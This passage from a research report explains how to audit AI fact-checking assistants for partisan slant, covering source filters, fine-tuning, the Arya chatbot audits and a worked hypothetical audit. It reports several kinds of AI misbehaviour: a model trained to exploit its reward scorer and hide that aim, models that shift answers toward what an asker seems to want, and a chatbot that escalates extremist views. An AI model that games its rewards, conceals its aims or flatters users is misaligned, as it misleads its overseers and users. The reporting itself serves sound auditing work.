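Most of the verdict changes were to or from "not enough information". These are defensible, since a person who learns that the only source is unreliable may reasonably withhold judgment. Reversals between "supports" and "refutes", which made up 13 to 40% of the changes in the main test, are harder to defend. Some might be reasonable when the sources conflict and the labels change which one deserves more weight. But in one model, 74% of the reversals occurred where every high-trust source became low-trust at once,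 which is a reason to doubt the original verdict but not to reverse it.

Stating the rule in the prompt didn't help. It raised the share of changed verdicts in 14 of 15 comparisons, in one case from 8.9% to 20.0%. Almost all of the increase came from changes to "not enough information". The prompt had also advised the model against committing to a verdict when it had only low-trust evidence, so the model was partly following instructions. An operator could exploit this sensitivity by adding low ratings for the other side's newspapers to a prompt like Caulfield's, without hiding any pages.

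DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on PolitiFact claims and found that evidence had its largest effect when it already contained the answer. They scored the models with macro F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that gives each label equal weight. Without documents, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Versions designed for longer reasoning did little better, and those that improved gained 0.06 on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models, which almost never cited a page. Adding summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised scores by 233% on average, and the best model reached 0.90.

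The summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, and the matching one was among the first three results 96% of the time, so the model often only had to copy the answer. Even without the summaries, GPT-4o's web search linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. The researchers conclude that models lack the right information more than the ability to reason about it. The same result should worry an auditor, because it gives no evidence that a model would reject verdicts from a partisan curator's database.

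### Partisan sites that resemble local news

An assistant's sources can be slanted even if its operator sets no filter. In September 2026 NewsGuard, which rates news websites, published an audit of seven chatbots' answers to election questions. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

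The rate was highest for ChatGPT, at 70.8% (17 of 24 answers), and lowest for Grok, at 29.2% (7 of 24). These samples are too small to rank the chatbots. If all seven chatbots had cited such sites equally often, differences this large would still arise by chance about one time in ten.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, although the test involved six of each. The progressive networks published much more often during the period, so the gap doesn't show that the chatbots preferred the left. The prompts involved twelve sites that NewsGuard had chosen, so the combined 48.2% isn't an estimate of how often chatbots cite such sites in general. The audit didn't measure whether the answers were wrong.

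NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. NPR, which doesn't sell ratings, found something similar a month later. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT picked up such sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. The network of sites appeared in 19 of ChatGPT's answers about competitive House races, roughly half the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

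In one test, NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site with 16 stories, all about McCann. Few outlets cover such a race in detail, so a few pages can supply most of the evidence. A fact-checking assistant would face the same shortage if a user asked about McCann's voting record. A source filter that excluded the Beacon could reduce the slant in this case, so an auditor shouldn't treat every filter as suspect.

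### Separating the evidence from the model

The auditor should first record which pages the assistant uses. OpenAI's search tool lists the pages each answer cites, and rhyannonjoy found that developers can also request a list of every page consulted. An outsider usually sees only the cited pages, so the auditor should ask the operator for the full list. If an assistant consults twelve pages from across the spectrum and cites three from one side, the slant comes from its choice of citations rather than from a filter on its sources.

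The auditor then runs the same claims through the underlying model with an unrestricted search. Two searches can return different pages by chance, so the auditor runs the underlying model twice to measure that variation. If its two runs have a Jaccard similarity of 0.40, and the assistant's similarity to either is 0.05, the assistant is using different sources. Axios's test had no such baseline, but chance is very unlikely to explain seven answers without any overlap.

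An auditor can also use the same log to detect a blocked site. Suppose one newspaper supplies 5% of the underlying model's links. If the assistant drew on the same sources, the chance that none of 59 links came from that newspaper would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Links within one answer often come from the same few sites, so the auditor should count only one link, chosen at random, from each answer.

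To find out whether the different pages matter, the auditor freezes the evidence and varies the model, then freezes the model and varies the evidence. Freezing the evidence means saving the pages and giving exactly the same text to each version with its search turned off. The earlier example had a gap between the parties of 12 points for the assistant and 8 for its underlying model. Running both prompts on both sets of pages might give these gaps:

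| | Pages from the assistant's search | Pages from an unrestricted search |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's system prompt | 12 points | 9 points |
| Plain prompt | 11 points | 8 points |

The assistant's pages add 3 points under either prompt, and its system prompt adds 1 point with either set of pages. Together they account for the customization's 4 points. If the pages had added 3 points under one prompt and nothing under the other, the slant would have depended on the combination of prompt and pages, perhaps because the prompt included an instruction to trust whatever most sources agreed on. This design would also have separated the effect of the personas from that of the source lists in the left and right checkers of He, Horne and Nevo.

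Some of the remaining 8 points could come from the open web rather than the underlying model. Giving the saved pages to models from other companies helps narrow this down. If they all show the gap, the underlying model is probably not the cause, unless the models share a slant. Smaller effects take more claims to detect. A 4-point effect took about 980 claims from each party, so the 3 points from the sources would take about 1,750 if the verdicts were equally variable.

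An outside auditor often can't turn off a public assistant's search, but can paste the pages into the chat and tell the assistant to use nothing else. The assistant may still rely on its training data. To check, the auditor should alter a figure in some of the pages, such as changing unemployment from 4.1% to 6.1%. If the verdict doesn't follow the altered figure, the assistant isn't using the pages. Recent and local claims work best because the answers are less likely to be in the training data.

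The auditor can also keep the text fixed and change only the outlet's name, attributing the same paragraph once to Fox News and once to NPR. If the verdict changes, the assistant is relying on the outlet's reputation. This test matches customized assistants more closely than TrustSwap's explicit labels do, since most operators leave the underlying model to judge outlets' reputations.

### Whose ratings of sources to use

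An auditor who calls a list of pages slanted, rather than just different from another list, has to judge the outlets on it. DeVerna and colleagues used reliability scores from NewsGuard's journalists and political scores from a dataset called DomainDemo. The political scores were based on who had shared each site on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, and ranged from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans). The sources that OpenAI's search models cited were mostly reliable and left-leaning by these measures. That remained true when the researchers left out PolitiFact, and when they used another list of reliability ratings.

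An audience score doesn't rely on an editor to decide which outlets are biased, but it measures who shares a site rather than what the site publishes. PolitiFact scored about −0.3, meaning Democrats share it more. They might do so because it is slanted, or because more of its checks embarrass Republicans, which could happen even if every verdict were correct. DeVerna and colleagues likewise leave open whether the leftward tilt in citations comes from the models and their search, or from a link between accuracy and political leaning among the available sources.

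Ratings by journalists measure quality more directly, but critics who distrust fact-checkers are unlikely to accept them, and NewsGuard profits from demand for its scores. Su and colleagues labeled sites by combining ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check with a list of about 150 sites and rules based on web addresses. Under these labels, the website of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, was a high-trust source on how many gang members ICE had removed. A single label for the whole site can't show that the agency has the records but also has an interest in the number.

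Site ratings also miss differences between articles on the same site. The Fox News article about Obama's popularity would count as a right-leaning source because of the outlet's audience, although the fact it reported was more welcome to Democrats. The auditor should therefore take a sample of the cited pages, remove the outlets' names, and have people from both parties judge which side each passage helps.

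For the rest, the auditor can report the results under two ratings made differently, such as one by journalists and one based on audiences. If both place the assistant's sources to the right of the underlying model's, the finding doesn't depend on trusting either rater. Where ownership is known, it is better evidence still, because it is a matter of record that readers can check without accepting anyone's opinion of the articles. For example, the Juneau Independent, an Alaskan news site, identified the Republican-aligned group One Nation as the publisher of the Alaska Navigator and American Independent Media as the publisher of the Alaska Independent.

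## Training: finding a slant in a fine-tuned model

Saving the pages and using a plain prompt removes the effects of the source filter and the system prompt. In the earlier example, this reduced the gap between the parties to 8 points, the same as the underlying model's. If the assistant had still shown an 11-point gap, while the public version of its underlying model showed 8, the extra 3 points would probably have come from fine-tuning.

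A slant from training is harder to trace than one from a prompt because the auditor has no sentence to read or delete. Each training example pairs a claim with an answer, such as "tariffs raise prices" with "false", and software adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that answer more probable. After thousands of examples, the effect is spread over billions of weights, which also help produce answers about chess or cooking.

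The auditor can rerun the claims with one training example removed only if the operator retrains the model. Some operators train only a small add-on, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. Anyone with both files can run the model with and without the adapter, but this shows only the total effect of the training.

### Models trained on partisan text

Early experiments showed that partisan text can slant a model's judgments. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two small models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts. The models' answers to the Political Compass quiz generally moved toward the slant of the text they were trained on. The researchers then trained versions of one model to detect misinformation. Versions trained on left-leaning text were better at catching misinformation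 from right-leaning outlets and worse at catching it from left-leaning ones, while those trained on right-leaning text showed the reverse.

Also in 2023, the researcher David Rozado fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to give conservative answers and called it RightWingGPT. Fine-tuning it cost less than $300 in computing. He later made a left-wing counterpart, and the two scored on opposite sides in political quizzes.

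Training can also shift a model's politics without partisan examples. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues in which training aimed only at truthfulness tended to produce a modest left-leaning bias. An operator therefore can't prove that a fine-tune is neutral by showing that nobody put political opinions into the training examples.

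### Arya's conflicting audits

Gab, a social network popular with the far right, advertises its chatbot Arya as built on Christian values and conservative principles. People use it much as they use Grok. In *Gab AI*, the campaign group Blue Square Alliance Against Hate counted more than 92,000 posts on X that tagged Arya within weeks of when it began taking questions there in July 2025. Arya had answered 62% of them.

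Two audits of Arya's politics reached opposite conclusions. In 2025, Brookings found that Arya was the most conservative of seven chatbots, at the far right of Pew's scale. When asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, the chatbot gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or declined.

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions, and a reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, 50% of Arya's answers were only left-leaning, 3% only right-leaning, and 47% gave both sides.

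The percentages for all six models are consistent with a test of 30 questions, so Arya's 3% was probably a single right-leaning answer. That would make the ratio 15 to 1, and the Post may have reached 12 by counting slightly differently. Either ratio depends heavily on that answer. If Arya had given two right-leaning answers, the 15-to-1 ratio would have dropped to about 7 to 1.

Format could explain part of the conflict, since the Post asked for free text instead of multiple-choice answers. Willison's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* describes a similar dispute from 2023, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that models were far more likely to answer open-ended questions without bias than multiple-choice ones. OpenAI has also criticized political quizzes for covering only a narrow range of behavior.

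Gab also had a reason to care about quizzes. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate quotes an email in which Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, boasted that Arya was the only model to test consistently in the "right-wing quadrant of the political compass". A company that wants this result could train its model on quiz-style questions, and the model might then learn to pick conservative options without learning to argue for them. Nobody outside Gab has shown that it did this, but when an operator advertises a test score, auditors have a good reason to use a different test.

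The Post's format had problems of its own. It limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, and some questions had a "right-leaning" answer that most conservatives would reject, such as using the military to conquer new territory. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* describes an attempt to repeat the test with two of the other models. With the Post's instructions, the results were similar to the published ones, but the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell as the author removed the restrictions:

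| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

A word limit can explain why an answer covers only one side, but not why that side was usually the left in Arya's answers. The fringe questions could explain some of that lean. The final row seems to cover 19 of the 30 questions. If the other 11 were all among Arya's 15 left-leaning answers, 4 left-leaning answers would remain and at most one right-leaning answer. Nobody has published such a retest of Arya, so this is only the most favorable case for Gab.

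Answers in the Post's "both sides" category could also have a slant, since an answer can mention both sides and still favor one. When other models rescored GPT-5.5's answers for the LessWrong post, 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left, although only 21.1% failed to discuss right-leaning arguments seriously. Many of the 47% of Arya's answers in the "both sides" category could likewise have favored the right.

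Instability can't explain the whole conflict between the two audits. Brookings asked Arya 80 questions three times each, and its answers differed on 42.5% of them. Arya also jumbled the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "ly agreeStrong". But random variation alone would usually move a model toward the middle, and one audit put Arya far to the right while the other put it clearly to the left.

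But using the most frequent of three answers made Arya look more consistent than it was. Suppose that every question had two options and that Arya chose the conservative one with probability q. The three answers would then differ with probability 3q(1 − q), which equals 42.5% if q is about 0.83. The most frequent answer would be conservative with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 0.92

Under these assumptions, an audit would record a conservative answer on 92% of questions, although users would get one only 83% of the time.

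Gab may also have changed the model between the tests. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested ten chatbots in long conversations that began with antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant prompts. They rated 162 of Arya's 180 responses as high-risk and found that 75.6% actively encouraged or escalated the user's views. Arya often went beyond agreeing with the user by adding conspiracy theories the user hadn't mentioned.

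That study used older versions of ChatGPT and Claude than the Post did, so it probably tested Arya earlier. If a new version moved Arya to the left, Gab would have released it shortly before the Post's test. That is possible, but there is no direct evidence for it. The same version could also produce both results if Arya responds to extremist prompts in this way but gives left-leaning answers to ordinary questions about taxes.

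Arya's slant may also come from its system prompt. In early 2024, Gilbert's *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* reported that Arya had output its instructions, which included "You are against vaccines". At least some of its slant therefore came from a prompt at the time. Brookings used the paid chat version and attributed Arya's conservatism to fine-tuning, but it did not inspect the model, and Gab has published nothing about how it trained Arya. If the Post used Arya through an API and replaced Gab's instructions with its own, the two audits tested the same weights under different prompts.

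The best-supported explanation is that the format and choice of questions affected the results, because the repeated tests on GPT-5.5 and Claude show how large those effects can be. A replaced prompt is also plausible but untested. An auditor could test both explanations by asking Arya the Post's questions on a single day, both as multiple choice and as free text, through the chat product and, if Gab permits it, through an API without Gab's instructions. None of the three audits measured whether Arya judges the two parties' factual claims differently, so they can't settle whether it would be a slanted fact-checker.

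The Post found a narrower effect in Grok 4.3. The model gave more left-leaning than right-leaning answers overall, but on trans rights it gave only right-leaning arguments, in line with Elon Musk's public position. The Decoder infers that someone deliberately altered the model's output on that topic. Such a change could come from training or from the prompt, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

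### Comparing a model before and after training

To attribute a slant to training, researchers need versions of the same model from before and after that training. In six families of open models, AlDahoul and Zaki compared each base model, trained only to continue text, with the assistant made from it by further training. They asked whether the further training had made the model more likely to doubt a claim when the poster had a lower-status job.

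The researchers took PolitiFact claims and attached randomly generated profiles, such as a line cook or an accountant in Minneapolis. The age, origin, favorite color and other details also varied. After asking "Is the claim true or false?", they read the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers and calculated

p = P(False) / (P(True) + P(False))

This measure can change even when the verdict doesn't. The main comparison used 1,792 claims and 30,466 prompts for each version of a model.

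Training made only two of the six model families, OLMo-2 32B and Tülu-3 70B, doubt lower-status posters more. Both were trained with Tülu-3, a published set of training methods and example conversations. For claims the model rated about equally likely to be true or false, the increase was roughly 0.9 percentage points in OLMo-2 and 0.8 in Tülu-3 70B. The other four families changed by between −0.1 and 0.5 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from noise. One of those four, Google's Gemma 3, had failed a positive control.

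The clearest comparison is between Tülu-3 70B and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B. Both started from the same base model, but only Tülu-3 70B became more suspicious of lower-status posters. This is good evidence that the effect came from the training method, but weaker evidence that other companies' methods have no such effect, because there were only a few model families to compare. When a profile card said "Occupation: Service worker" instead of giving the job in a natural biography, the effect remained in Tülu-3 70B but disappeared in OLMo-2.

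The researchers examined OLMo-2's internal state, which at each layer is a long list of numbers that changes as the model processes text. They compared these lists for pairs of prompts that differed only in the poster's job, and averaged the differences. This gave them a "status direction" that they could add to the model's state to imitate giving the poster a lower-status job.

Adding the pattern made the base model more likely to answer "true" and the trained model more likely to answer "false". In both cases, the effect was about as large as the effect of changing the job in the prompt. The researchers could also identify the job from the model's internal state almost perfectly both before and after training. Training had therefore reversed the effect of this information on the model's answer, without making the model better at detecting the job.

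The reversal happened during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations. This training stage is the most like what an operator does when fine-tuning an assistant on claims and verdicts. The researchers found the pattern in 400 claims, then wrote down their predictions and confirmed them on 400 new claims.

Even a search of all 866,138 conversations used in OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning did not reveal the cause. Lower-status jobs appeared in 0.43% of the users' messages and professional jobs in 3.11%, and claims attributed to someone with a named job were rare. No single source paired lower-status jobs with replies expressing doubt. The effect probably came from many examples that look harmless on their own.

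An auditor who looked only at verdicts would have reached a more favorable conclusion about the same training. Changing the poster's job altered about 2% of OLMo-2's verdicts. In the base model, these changes favored lower-status posters by a net 0.9 percentage points, but after training they almost balanced out. By this measure, training removed a bias, but the probabilities show that it also introduced slight suspicion.

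### Commercial models and party labels

On October 10, 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki put the 800 claims from the OLMo-2 experiments to seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. None of the models doubted lower-status posters more. The only clear difference was in Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated their claims 0.62 points less likely to be false on a 100-point scale. Because the companies don't release their base models, the test couldn't show whether training had caused or removed any effect.

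For Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the finding is based on their numerical ratings, because the positive control failed on their one-word verdicts. GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku 4.5 were also poor fact-checkers without search, labeling 68 to 70% of the true claims false.

Party labels are more relevant to a political audit. The researchers compared how the six open model families judged 552 politically neutral claims when the poster was described as a "Proud Democrat", a "Proud Republican" or neither. Training shifted verdicts against Republicans, relative to Democrats, by about 0.8 percentage points in Llama-3.1 70B and about 2.6 in Tülu-3 70B. In OLMo-2, it shifted them the other way by about one point. Since the two models built on the same Llama base moved in the same direction, the researchers suggest that the direction depends on the base model and not on the training method.

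The pattern rests on only three models, and the researchers treat it as a secondary result. Three model families also judged Democrats' posts false less often than posts with no party label. The models may have been reacting to people describing themselves at all, and a comparison with unlabeled profiles can't rule that out. Testing with neutral claims may also miss a partisan premise.

### Three mistakes in measuring the effect of training

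AlDahoul and Zaki also describe three mistakes that misled them earlier in the project. The first was how they corrected for the model's growing accuracy. Training makes a model better at separating true claims from false ones, and they wanted to know whether bias grew by more than this improvement would explain. They therefore multiplied the base model's gap between posters by about 2.5 before subtracting it from the trained model's gap. With this correction, a small OLMo-2 model appeared to have developed a bias of 0.069 on their scale.

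The actual change was only 0.011. Gaps of −0.039 before training and −0.028 after it would produce both figures:

simple change = −0.028 − (−0.039) = 0.011

rescaled change = −0.028 − 2.5 × (−0.039) ≈ 0.069

The model slightly favored lower-status posters both times, and the multiplication created most of the apparent change. An auditor comparing an assistant with its underlying model should therefore report the simple difference first.

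Training also changes how a model reacts to irrelevant details. In one case, the reaction to an emoji showing the poster's favorite color changed as much as the reaction to the poster's job. An auditor should therefore measure the noise floor, meaning the size of the model's reactions to irrelevant details, both before and after training. Measuring it only afterward can't show how much training changed it.

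The third mistake was to trust results from models that couldn't do the task. Five of the 11 models tested failed a basic check. Two could barely distinguish true claims from false ones, two failed a positive control, and one gave the words "true" and "false" a combined probability of no more than 3% after training. Without these checks, some of the five models' results would have looked like ordinary findings about bias.

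### What each level of access allows

| What the auditor has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Comparing verdicts, running swap tests and requesting falsity scores |
| Token probabilities | Detecting shifts too small to change a verdict |
| Versions from before and after training | Attributing a shift to training, and sometimes to one stage of it |
| Internal activations (the model's state as it processes text) | Finding how the model represents a detail and testing whether this affects its answer |
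| Training examples | Searching for the material that caused the shift |

Detecting a small effect from answers alone takes many claims. If a swap changes 2% of verdicts, then by the formula given earlier, detecting a net shift of 0.9 points takes about 1,940 claims. Token probabilities can reduce that number, but companies often withhold them. The researchers could read probabilities from only one of the seven commercial models, GPT-4o, and had to ask the other six for a rating.

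Open models give an outsider much more to work with. AlDahoul and Zaki needed only about 30 hours of rented processor time for all their work on open models. If an operator names the open model an assistant is based on, anyone can download the original and test it. But to examine the assistant itself, the auditor still needs the operator's fine-tuned weights, or at least a way to run it with a plain prompt.

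*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how much access matters when investigators look for a model's hidden aim. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the software that scored its answers, and not to reveal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

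The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Their task was also harder than looking for a partisan slant, where an auditor already knows what kind of difference to look for and can measure it in the verdicts. Auditing a fine-tune that is unfair only on one obscure topic would be closer to the teams' task. An auditor with only the answers might never ask about that topic, but one with the training examples could search them for it.

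## A complete audit, and who could be trusted to run it

A tool can pass a swap test while its source filter hides half the evidence, and it can cite only partisan pages and still give fair verdicts. A complete audit therefore has to combine the tests, and the auditor has to decide how to interpret the results before seeing them.

Sorrel, a hypothetical assistant, advertises "nonpartisan fact-checks". Its operator names the underlying model and publishes the system prompt, which mentions no political party. The operator doesn't publish the source filter but agrees to give the auditor a log of the pages Sorrel consults.

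### Rules the auditor fixes first

The auditor writes a plan, dates it and gives a copy to an outsider before submitting any claims. The plan counts "mostly false" or worse as false, and defines the gap as the share of party A's claims rated false minus party B's. The smallest slant worth reporting is 4 points. A gap, or a difference between two gaps, counts as established if it is at least that large and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The plan also lists the possible findings:

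| Finding | Results that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Slanted by its customization | Sorrel's gap is established, and so is the amount by which it exceeds the underlying model's gap |
| Slanted like its underlying model | Both gaps are established and point the same way, and the interval for the difference between them lies within 4 points of zero |
| Inaccurate but not slanted | Sorrel makes clearly more errors than human checkers do on the same claims, and the interval for its gap lies within 4 points of zero |
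| Not shown | Anything else, including a failed positive control |

A finding of "not shown" can mean either that the audit was too small or that the tool did well, so the auditor has to publish the interval with the finding. An interval from −2 to 3 points rules out a slant of 4, while one from −6 to 9 rules out very little. All four findings concern the average over topics. The plan includes one further comparison, between topics, because opposite leans could cancel out in that average.

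### The audit of Sorrel

The auditor draws 1,000 claims from each party's television ads and floor speeches, half true and half false, all of which an official record can settle. This sample is about enough to detect a 4-point effect of the customization.

The audit starts with a pilot on 200 other claims. Sorrel gives the same verdict twice on 94% of them, and 87% of its verdicts are right. With the positive control, a note about the speaker's earlier false posts, the share of claims rated false rises by 9 percentage points, so Sorrel reacts to information about the speaker.

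The swap test uses 600 claims. Changing the senator's party changes 60 verdicts, 33 against party A and 27 against party B, for a net shift of 1 point against party A (interval −1.5 to 3.5). Changing the senator's star sign changes almost as many verdicts, 54. Sorrel therefore doesn't seem to treat speakers differently by party, and an auditor who stopped here would have cleared it.

The main comparison gives a different picture:

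| | Sorrel, party A | Sorrel, party B | Underlying model, party A | Underlying model, party B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims rated false (of 500) | 85 | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| False claims rated false (of 500) | 450 | 425 | 440 | 435 |
| All claims rated false (of 1,000) | 535 | 465 | 480 | 470 |
| "Unverifiable" or no answer (of 1,000) | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Sorrel's gap is 7 points and the underlying model's is 1, so the customization adds 6 points. About 12% of verdicts differ between the two, which gives an interval of 3 to 9 points for that increase. The underlying model's gap could easily be due to chance.

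Most of the damage is to party A's true claims. If one in five of each party's claims across all the ads and speeches is false, Sorrel would call about 32% of party A's claims false and 23% of party B's. Refusals make the difference larger. Sorrel answers "unverifiable" or gives no answer for 60 of party A's true claims and 25 of party B's, so only 71% of party A's true claims get "half true" or better, compared with 87% of party B's.

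The auditor finds a possible cause in the source log. The pages from two runs of the underlying model have a Jaccard similarity of 0.41, but Sorrel's pages have a similarity of only 0.12 to those from either run. A nonpartisan budget office supplies 6% of the underlying model's links, counting one per answer, and none of Sorrel's. When the auditor saves both sets of pages and runs each set under both system prompts, Sorrel's pages add 5 points and its system prompt adds 1.

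The cutpoints look fair. With the same official table pasted in for both sides, the threshold for "mostly false" differs between the parties by 1 point on a 100-point falsity scale, with a margin of 4. Four weeks later, the auditor repeats the main comparison on 2,000 new claims, and the customization adds 5 points.

The audit found that Sorrel's customization slanted it against party A on both dates, by about 6 points and then 5, mainly through its source filter. This doesn't show that the operator intended the slant. The filter might be a list of newspapers that somebody thought reputable, and the budget office might be missing because it isn't a newspaper.

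The searches would cost less than $100 at the rate quoted earlier. But checking 4,000 claims against official records at 15 minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work, so it matters who pays for an audit.

### When the tool adapts to the auditor

The numbers above rest on the assumption that Sorrel would have given anyone the same verdicts. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested that assumption for political questionnaires. Sycophancy here means that a model adjusts its answers to what it infers the user wants. They gave six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1) the Political Compass Test, Pew's political quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. They then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 most partisan survey questions,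 varying only what the asker said about themselves. The main experiment produced 30,990 responses.

When the asker gave no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the 500 partisan questions, their answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 70 to 77% of the time. That share fell to 14 to 43% when the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to 85 to 93% when it began "As a progressive Democrat". An asker who claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI got nearly the same answers as one who gave no introduction.

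Törnberg and Schimmel report that the shift to the right was 8.0 times as large as the shift to the left. All six models shifted further right than left, so the direction is solid, but the ratio is not, because it divides by a leftward shift close to zero. That leftward shift disappeared when they averaged four runs instead of using one. As a share of questions, the shift was 28 to 62 points to the right and 10 to 17 points to the left, and the models had less room to move left.

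To explain the asymmetry, the researchers asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. When the asker gave no introduction, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of an unidentified asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, usually because of the multiple-choice format. The researchers conclude that an audit partly measures how a model adjusts its answers to suit whoever it infers is auditing it.

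That is plausible but not proven. The models placed the unidentified asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. A model may also name the Democratic answer because it treats that answer as correct and predicts that the asker wants a correct one. The conservative introduction could work as an instruction to answer like a conservative, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly explains part of the shift. They argue that it doesn't explain the whole shift, because the models that leaned furthest left at first also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). But that correlation comes from only six models, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right.

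They could not find a neutral way to ask either. Introducing the asker as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American" moved answers less than a tenth as much as introducing the asker as a conservative did. So many ordinary users would probably see the left lean that appears with no introduction, but it doesn't predict what a declared conservative would see.

They also found that the Political Compass Test is unbalanced. By their coding, agreeing is the right-wing answer to 36 of its 62 statements and the left-wing answer to 20. A model that mildly agreed with everything would score about 0.26 points to the right on a scale from −2 to 2. The models scored left anyway, so this imbalance makes the test understate their lean.

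The experiment covered opinions, whereas a verdict on a budget figure can be checked against a table. A fact-checking assistant may therefore adapt less to its user, but an auditor has to test this by submitting part of the sample with no introduction, as a supporter of each party, and as someone who gives an introduction but states no politics. The auditor should report the gap for each version. If Sorrel's gap were 11 points for party B's supporters and 3 for party A's, reporting only the average of 7 would hide that the tool shifts its verdicts toward what each side wants to hear.

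### Other ways an audit can go wrong

**Silent updates.** If the daily test described earlier shows a sudden change during an audit, the auditor should analyze the results from before and after that day separately. Repeating the audit later, as in Sorrel's case, shows whether the finding still holds.

**Personalization.** An assistant that remembers past conversations may give the auditor different verdicts from those it gives other users. Testing with new accounts solves only part of this, since most users have a conversation history. The auditor also needs accounts with a few weeks of ordinary conversations, some liberal, some conservative and some about nonpolitical subjects such as football.

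If an operator knows the test claims, it can correct only the verdicts on those claims. The auditor should therefore keep half the claims secret and submit them from ordinary accounts, worded as a user might type them. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret half, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list, lets outsiders confirm later that the auditor didn't swap claims after seeing the results. A gap of 1 point on the public claims and 7 on the secret ones would suggest that the operator had prepared for the test. After use, the secret claims should move to the public half and be replaced with new ones.

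An auditor who writes the test claims can bias the result through the choice of claims. Random sampling prevents most of this, but someone still has to write the mirrored claims and the claims about narrow topics. Two teams, one from each side of politics, can each write half of these and challenge the other's. The auditor then reports the results by team. If Sorrel's gap is 6 points on both teams' claims, it hardly matters who wrote them. If the gap is 12 points on one team's claims and zero on the other's, the result depends on the choice of claims, and the auditor has to find out why.

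### Possible auditors and their interests

Developers have the best access, including the weights, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already run their own political tests. But they also choose the test and decide whether to publish a bad result. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that companies can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and that the model card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". A developer's test is still useful if it comes with the questions and raw answers, because outsiders can repeat it.

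Academics have less to gain from a particular result, although a striking finding is easier to publish than a null one. They also know how to recruit a panel of raters. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. People perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, followed by those of xAI, which advertises its lack of bias.

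Because the two parties agree, those ratings are hard to dismiss as partisan, but they measure how an answer sounds. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, acknowledges that people may think a correct answer is biased and a neutral-sounding one is correct. He also says such surveys are too expensive to run regularly, which is a serious limitation when a prompt can change overnight.

News outlets can act faster and have produced some of the best evidence on Grok and Truth Social, but they compete with chatbots and want the chatbots to cite them. Fox News reported that when ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were asked for the latest developments about Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, they largely ignored its story about his old Reddit posts. The omission may be real, but the evidence is one question about a Democrat, with no matching question about a Republican, and the missing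 source was Fox itself.

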